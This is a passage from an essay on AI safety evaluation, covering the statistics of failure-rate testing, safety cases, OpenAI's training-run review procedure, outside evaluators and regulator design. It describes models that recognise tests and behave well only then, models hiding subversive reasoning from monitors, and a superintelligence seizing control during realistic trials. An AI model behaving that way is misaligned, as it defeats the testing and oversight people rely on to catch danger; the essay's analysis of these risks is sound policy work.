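One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If engineers fix the fault, they have to run new trials, and they can't keep repeating the test until they get a clean result. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. A laboratory that ran the test twenty times on that system would have a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result to show the regulator. Developers should therefore register their tests in advance and report all of them.

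The trials also have to be independent. If testers think of 30 situations and write a hundred versions of each, they have 3,000 trials. But a system that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others too, so the 3,000 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones.

Even a large, honestly run test covers only situations like those it includes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when staff started using a model that could work on long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring, and then restored limited access. This was a sensible response, but it depended on the failures being ones people could recover from.

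A system that can tell when people are testing it causes a worse problem. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 trials could then reveal a fault, so a clean result supports a limit of 1% rather than 0.1%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean trials can set a limit. In practice, testers don't know what proportion it recognises. OpenAI has suggested that developers track how often models recognise tests and stop if the rate passes a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That helps when a model's output shows that it has recognised a test, but not when the output gives no sign of it.

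The arithmetic is least useful when a single failure can't be undone. Suppose a superintelligence will make a million decisions, any of which could be fatal, and people will accept a 1% chance of disaster overall. The failure rate per decision would have to be below about one in 100 million, and it would take some 300 million trials without a failure to support that figure. The trials would also have to be realistic, but a fully realistic trial would give the system a real chance to take control, which is what the testers are trying to prevent. Testing alone therefore can't show that a superintelligence is safe enough, though it can show that a system is too dangerous to use.

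### What a safety case adds

A safety case combines test results with other reasons for confidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The paper notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a company would also have to explain why a system is safe enough to train.

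Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, is examining OpenAI's models in a way that illustrates how the parts of a safety case fit together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, known as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
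- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

If people could not detect the reasoning behind subversion, clean tests and a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence, because a model might have been hiding its plans. OpenAI has already found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than an earlier model, so a critic should start by questioning whether people can detect that reasoning. Ball had asked Tegmark what positive statements anyone could make about the safety of such a general system, since aviation regulators approve particular parts instead of demanding proof that a plane won't crash. Apollo's four claims partly answer him because people can investigate each one separately, although three are still claims that something does not happen.

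On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Full safety cases were "an aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes its argument, covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
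2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. The board's safety committee can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.
5. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff begin a plan to pause all the affected runs.

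The dissent report is the best part of this procedure. People who have spent months on a project are bad at finding reasons to stop it, so somebody else has that job. The individual vetoes also make caution easier, since one worried leader doesn't have to persuade the others. The leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI would consider this when assessing that person's performance.

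The proposal covers only training with reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, so it doesn't apply to the release of a model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release. But its advisory group and board committee "may" review these decisions, which leaves it unclear when they must. As under the Preparedness Framework, nobody outside OpenAI and its board can stop a model from going ahead.

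### Who should judge the evidence

OpenAI has started letting outsiders examine some of its evidence. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four groups. Mowshowitz describes the groups' work and limits.

| Group | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers without anyone noticing | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed |
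| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they cover | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside the models | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of Apollo's terms are quite good. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions, so the public can see where evidence is missing.

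Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements with them fall well short of that. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, they can speak only to certain staff, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. They also can't stop a training run, and OpenAI decides what to do about their findings, even if those findings are accurate and important.

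An assessor's independence also depends on who chooses and pays it. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on its client. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but an assessor shouldn't be receiving offers from a company it may have to judge. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027. That body could usefully standardise what a safety case must contain, but it would be a poor final judge because its founders would be the companies whose cases it judged.

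A public regulator could charge every developer a fee and choose the assessors itself, so that developers couldn't reward lenient assessors. It would also need the power to refuse permission. Ball doubts that a government could run such a scheme well, and he may be right that it would be slow. But he accepts that suing a company afterwards doesn't work for the largest disasters, since the damage could exceed everything the company owns. A lawsuit would also be impossible if everyone were dead. For a system that might cause such a disaster, a slow regulator is better than letting the developer assess itself.

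### Conditions that never lift and conditions that lift too easily

A lifting condition can fail because nobody could ever meet it. The clearest sign is that the judge can't describe any evidence that would change the verdict, which seems to be Fry's position. Other signs are a standard of zero risk and a demand for evidence that only forbidden research could produce. Judges may also add a requirement each time a builder meets the last one, without having learned anything new about the danger. People who want a permanent ban should argue for one openly, because an impossible condition hides what they are asking others to give up.

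Interest groups could produce the same result. Ball expects that once a regulator can block AI systems, professions and companies that fear competition will lobby it to refuse systems that threaten jobs. If a panel set up to prevent extinction rejects systems to protect jobs, it is no longer applying the lifting condition. The law can guard against this by listing the harms the panel may consider and letting builders appeal when it goes beyond them.

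A condition can also fail in the opposite way, if builders can meet it by applying pressure or gaining control over the judges. Warning signs include a standard that changes shortly before a launch, tests that a laboratory repeats until the system passes, reviewers who move to jobs at the companies they review, and people losing their jobs after they raise problems.

The last sign can be hard to interpret. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that their safety concerns played a part. The researchers warned that the dismissals would discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate, but the warning could be correct even if OpenAI's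 account is true, because staff who are unsure what they may share are likely to share less. A regulator should therefore give staff a protected way to report evidence to it directly.

OpenAI's pauses show why people should decide in advance how much evidence is enough. In August, OpenAI put its largest training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and restarted it ten days later. The September halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The company improved its safeguards and can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But it hadn't published how much evidence it needed, so nobody outside can tell whether it restarted because it had enough or because it was impatient.

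OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since made a better proposal. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that, in an essay of 22 November, he called on developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they must make before crossing each capability threshold. Outsiders would also have to be able to check the measurements. InfoCom reports that they can't yet do this for the perplexity scores OpenAI wants to use for the thresholds, because the company calculates them with its own internal code.

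If the judges publish what evidence they require before anyone collects it, builders know what they have to show and the public can see whether the judges accepted less. The judges will sometimes need to raise the standard, for instance if a model turns out to have recognised that it was being tested. They should then explain what they have learned and what evidence would now be enough. They should also review every refusal on a fixed date, because much of the harm from waiting falls on people who are old or ill. The next review can correct a wrongful refusal for those who are still alive, but a wrongful approval may leave nobody to correct it.
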